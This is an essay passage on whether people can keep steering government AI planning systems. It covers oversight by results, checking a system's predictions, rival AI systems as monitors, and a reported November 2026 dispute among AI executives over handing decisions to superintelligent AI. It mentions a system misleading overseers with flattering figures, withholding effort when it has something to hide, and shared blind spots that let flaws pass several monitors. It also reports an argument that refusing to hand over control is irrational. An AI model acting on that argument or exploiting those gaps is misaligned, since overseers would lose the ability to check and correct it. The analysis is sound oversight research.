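Voters can dismiss a government after a recession without knowing what caused it. People who oversee an AI system in this way need to know whether things have got better or worse, and need the power to reverse a decision or replace the system. They don't need a model of society or of the system.

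Judging a planning system by its results works well when decisions are frequent and their results come quickly. Suppose a sound system makes a serious mistake in 10% of its decisions and a flawed one does so in 15%. To catch a flawed system four times in five and wrongly suspect a sound one at most one time in twenty, overseers need the results of about 250 decisions. A tax office that sends out thousands of letters has enough results within days, but a government that makes ten major decisions a year would need 25 years.

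Delay makes matters worse. If officials adjust a policy every year but its harm takes four years to appear, then by the earlier calculation for late readings, no proportional correction can contain a harm that grows by more than 25% a year. If the first mistake is irreversible, judging the policy by its result comes too late to prevent the harm.

Overseers also need measurements that the system and its operators can't distort. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China, provincial statistics overstated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. An AI system that both ran a food programme and reported its results could mislead its overseers in the same way, even without being dishonest, because officials could give it flattering documents.

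Complaints from the public are another source of measurements. According to Farrell and Shalizi, AI summaries pick out broad patterns well but are poor at detecting rare and unexpected comments. The first report of a new kind of harm is usually rare and unexpected, so an AI summary may miss it.

### Setting goals while AI plans

People could instead decide what they want and leave the planning to AI. Suppose a health minister asks for the shortest average wait for an operation that a fixed budget allows. One plan would cut the wait from 20 weeks to 12 for everybody. Another would cut the average to 10 weeks by reducing the wait to under 8 weeks in towns and letting it rise to 30 in the countryside, where a tenth of the patients live. The system chooses the second plan because the minister asked for the shortest average. The minister, who never sees the first plan, might well have preferred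 it.

A minister who knew that such a trade-off existed could have ruled out the second plan. So people who set goals need to know something about society, at least which goals conflict and who loses out. Farrell and Shalizi argue that optimisation offers no objective way to settle such conflicts. They cite the American Work Projects Administration, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Such choices arise at every level of an organisation, so a system that receives only general goals from the top will make thousands of them itself.

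People in this role also need a model of the AI system that is good enough to predict whether it will pursue the stated goal in new situations. This model may be easier to build than a model of society, because researchers can rerun a network under different conditions and change its internal representations. But a few successful tests don't show what the system would do with much more power or in an unprecedented crisis.

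If the plan's consequences can be reversed, the minister can restate the goal after the first complaints from the countryside. Otherwise, somebody has to find the problem before the plan goes ahead.

### Sharing the model

People can check a plan without a complete model of society. Someone checking the two-state thermostat needed only four facts about the room, and a plan to close a hospital may likewise depend on a few predictions about travel times, staff and demand elsewhere. The system would have to provide these predictions in advance, in terms that people can measure. The ministry would need staff who can test them against its records, and enough time to do it.

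People could prevent an irreversible mistake this way, but they can check only the predictions that the system has listed. Suppose the closure would also cause the local nursing school to shut, and the plan doesn't mention it. The plan could be a bad one even if every prediction in it is right. To notice the omission, somebody must know enough about the town to think of the nursing school. Overseers therefore need a broad model of society that is independent of the system's, even if it is much less accurate.

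The ministry could also close one hospital and wait a year before closing the other nine. That would split one large irreversible decision into smaller ones and let people learn from the results. It would not reveal effects that appear only when all ten have closed, and in an emergency there may be no time to wait.

### Experts, amplifiers and rival machines

Government officials already use models that they don't hold themselves. For example, a minister who approves a flood barrier usually can't do the hydrology. On this view, relying on AI would continue this practice.

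The comparison is fair, and it shows that the third step describes an ordinary situation. But relying on experts works partly because other experts can check their work, and because the experts live in the country they advise and bear some of the consequences. If many ministries consult copies of one AI system, a second opinion will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. And if universities have stopped training human experts, a ministry that discovers the problem late can't quickly hire any.

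Ashby took a more hopeful view in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right possibility from many, so anything that amplifies a person's power to select also amplifies their intelligence, much as an engine amplifies muscle. A machine could narrow a vast number of possibilities to a few and leave the person to choose among them.

Suppose a minister has a million possible plans and an AI system narrows them to eight. Selecting one plan from a million takes about 20 bits of information, of which the system supplies about 17 and the minister 3. This is a great help if the system selected by the minister's standards. If it used other standards, the minister can only choose among eight plans that meet those instead. The minister also has to predict how each plan would turn out, or trust the system's description. Voters have long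 relied on civil servants and politicians to amplify their choices in a similar way, since an election between two parties supplies at most one bit every few years.

People might also recover the model from the AI system's choices, as Richens and colleagues did with their small agents. But a society described by only 30 yes-or-no features would have more than a billion possible states, and a full table would need about 10¹⁸ probabilities for every action. Nobody could read that table without another AI system. The procedure also assumes that the agent does its best on every question, which a system with something to hide might not do. The procedure looks more useful for checking a few important predictions.

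Rival AI systems could check each other, and their disagreement would be a useful warning even to people with no model of their own. The check is weaker if the systems tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each of two systems misses 10% of the serious flaws in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the flaws get past both. If they learned from much the same data and neither can detect a particular 8% of the flaws, just over 8% get past both, and a third system with the same blind spot would hardly help.

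*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. This would give more people the power to check. It would help most if the systems came from different sources and people chose truthful ones. In their strongest version of the worry, the same notes suggest that many people would not choose truthful systems.

### The dispute of November 2026

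In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to *superintelligent* AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from 25 November, describes the views of some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. According to people familiar with internal discussions, these employees think humanity will safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

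Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in a February interview that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

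Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, reports that he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. However, Castro reports that the post pointed to essays and interviews where he had advocated democratic oversight.

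Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

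Those rivals had spoken out without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

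On paper, Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject rule by AI. But the four-step argument doesn't require anybody to hand over formal power. Predicting the effects of a pension reform is a task an AI system could complete from start to finish, so it doesn't count as governing under Amodei's distinction. A parliament could debate and vote on every reform and still have no basis for its choice except the system's forecast. Requiring people to make the final decision, which is one way to read "human control", would not prevent this. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, comes closer to the problem with his fear that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

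OpenAI's proposal is relevant to the second step, because people can more easily check a system that isn't too far ahead of them. But every leading developer would have to accept the limit. The limit also wouldn't protect a ministry whose staff had stopped making forecasts, since even a modest system could then be the only one with a model.

Another part of the dispute is about values, which no theorem can settle. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It compares human decision-making with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Amodei, however, has said publicly that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would refuse the handover even if the AI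 system were good enough to satisfy someone who cares only about results.

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. In an October lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said they share "the intuition that it is inevitable" and urged the audience to reject that intuition. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stating that the views were his own. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived.

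Such a belief could help make itself true. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a ministry that expects AI to do all its forecasting within five years has little reason to train forecasters now, and may then have no choice but to rely on AI. The belief could also have the opposite effect, if people who fear a handover organise to prevent it.

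### Observations that would tell the outcomes apart

Officials' signatures on decisions don't show whether they could have decided otherwise. Some tests would be more informative:

| Test or event | If people can still steer | If they depend on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors slip a serious error into some of the system's plans | Officials find most of the errors | Officials approve the plans |
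| An election changes the government's priorities | Plans change, and results follow | Plans or results hardly change |
| Two AI systems recommend opposite policies | Officials can test the predictions that divide them | Officials follow their usual supplier |
| The ministry works on a new problem without AI for a month | It produces a slower but usable plan | It postpones the decision or repeats an old one |

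The test with planted errors is the easiest to run. It should include plans that leave out an important effect, because those test whether the staff have a model of their own. The election is a better test of whether voters have any influence, but it is slow, and outside events can also affect the results.

A ministry could fail all four tests and still be getting excellent advice. To find out whether the system serves the public, outsiders would have to measure results independently and see who gains. If most of the gains went to the system's owners or a few officials, that would fit the concentration of power that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers more likely. If even the owners and officials could no longer change what the system did, that would fit the fuller loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

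Jedlička's objection is testable too. If governments withdraw AI systems from some decisions because of public protest and can still make those decisions competently, the gradual scenarios have underestimated resistance. If governments promise to withdraw the systems but find that nobody else can do the work, the protest has come too late.
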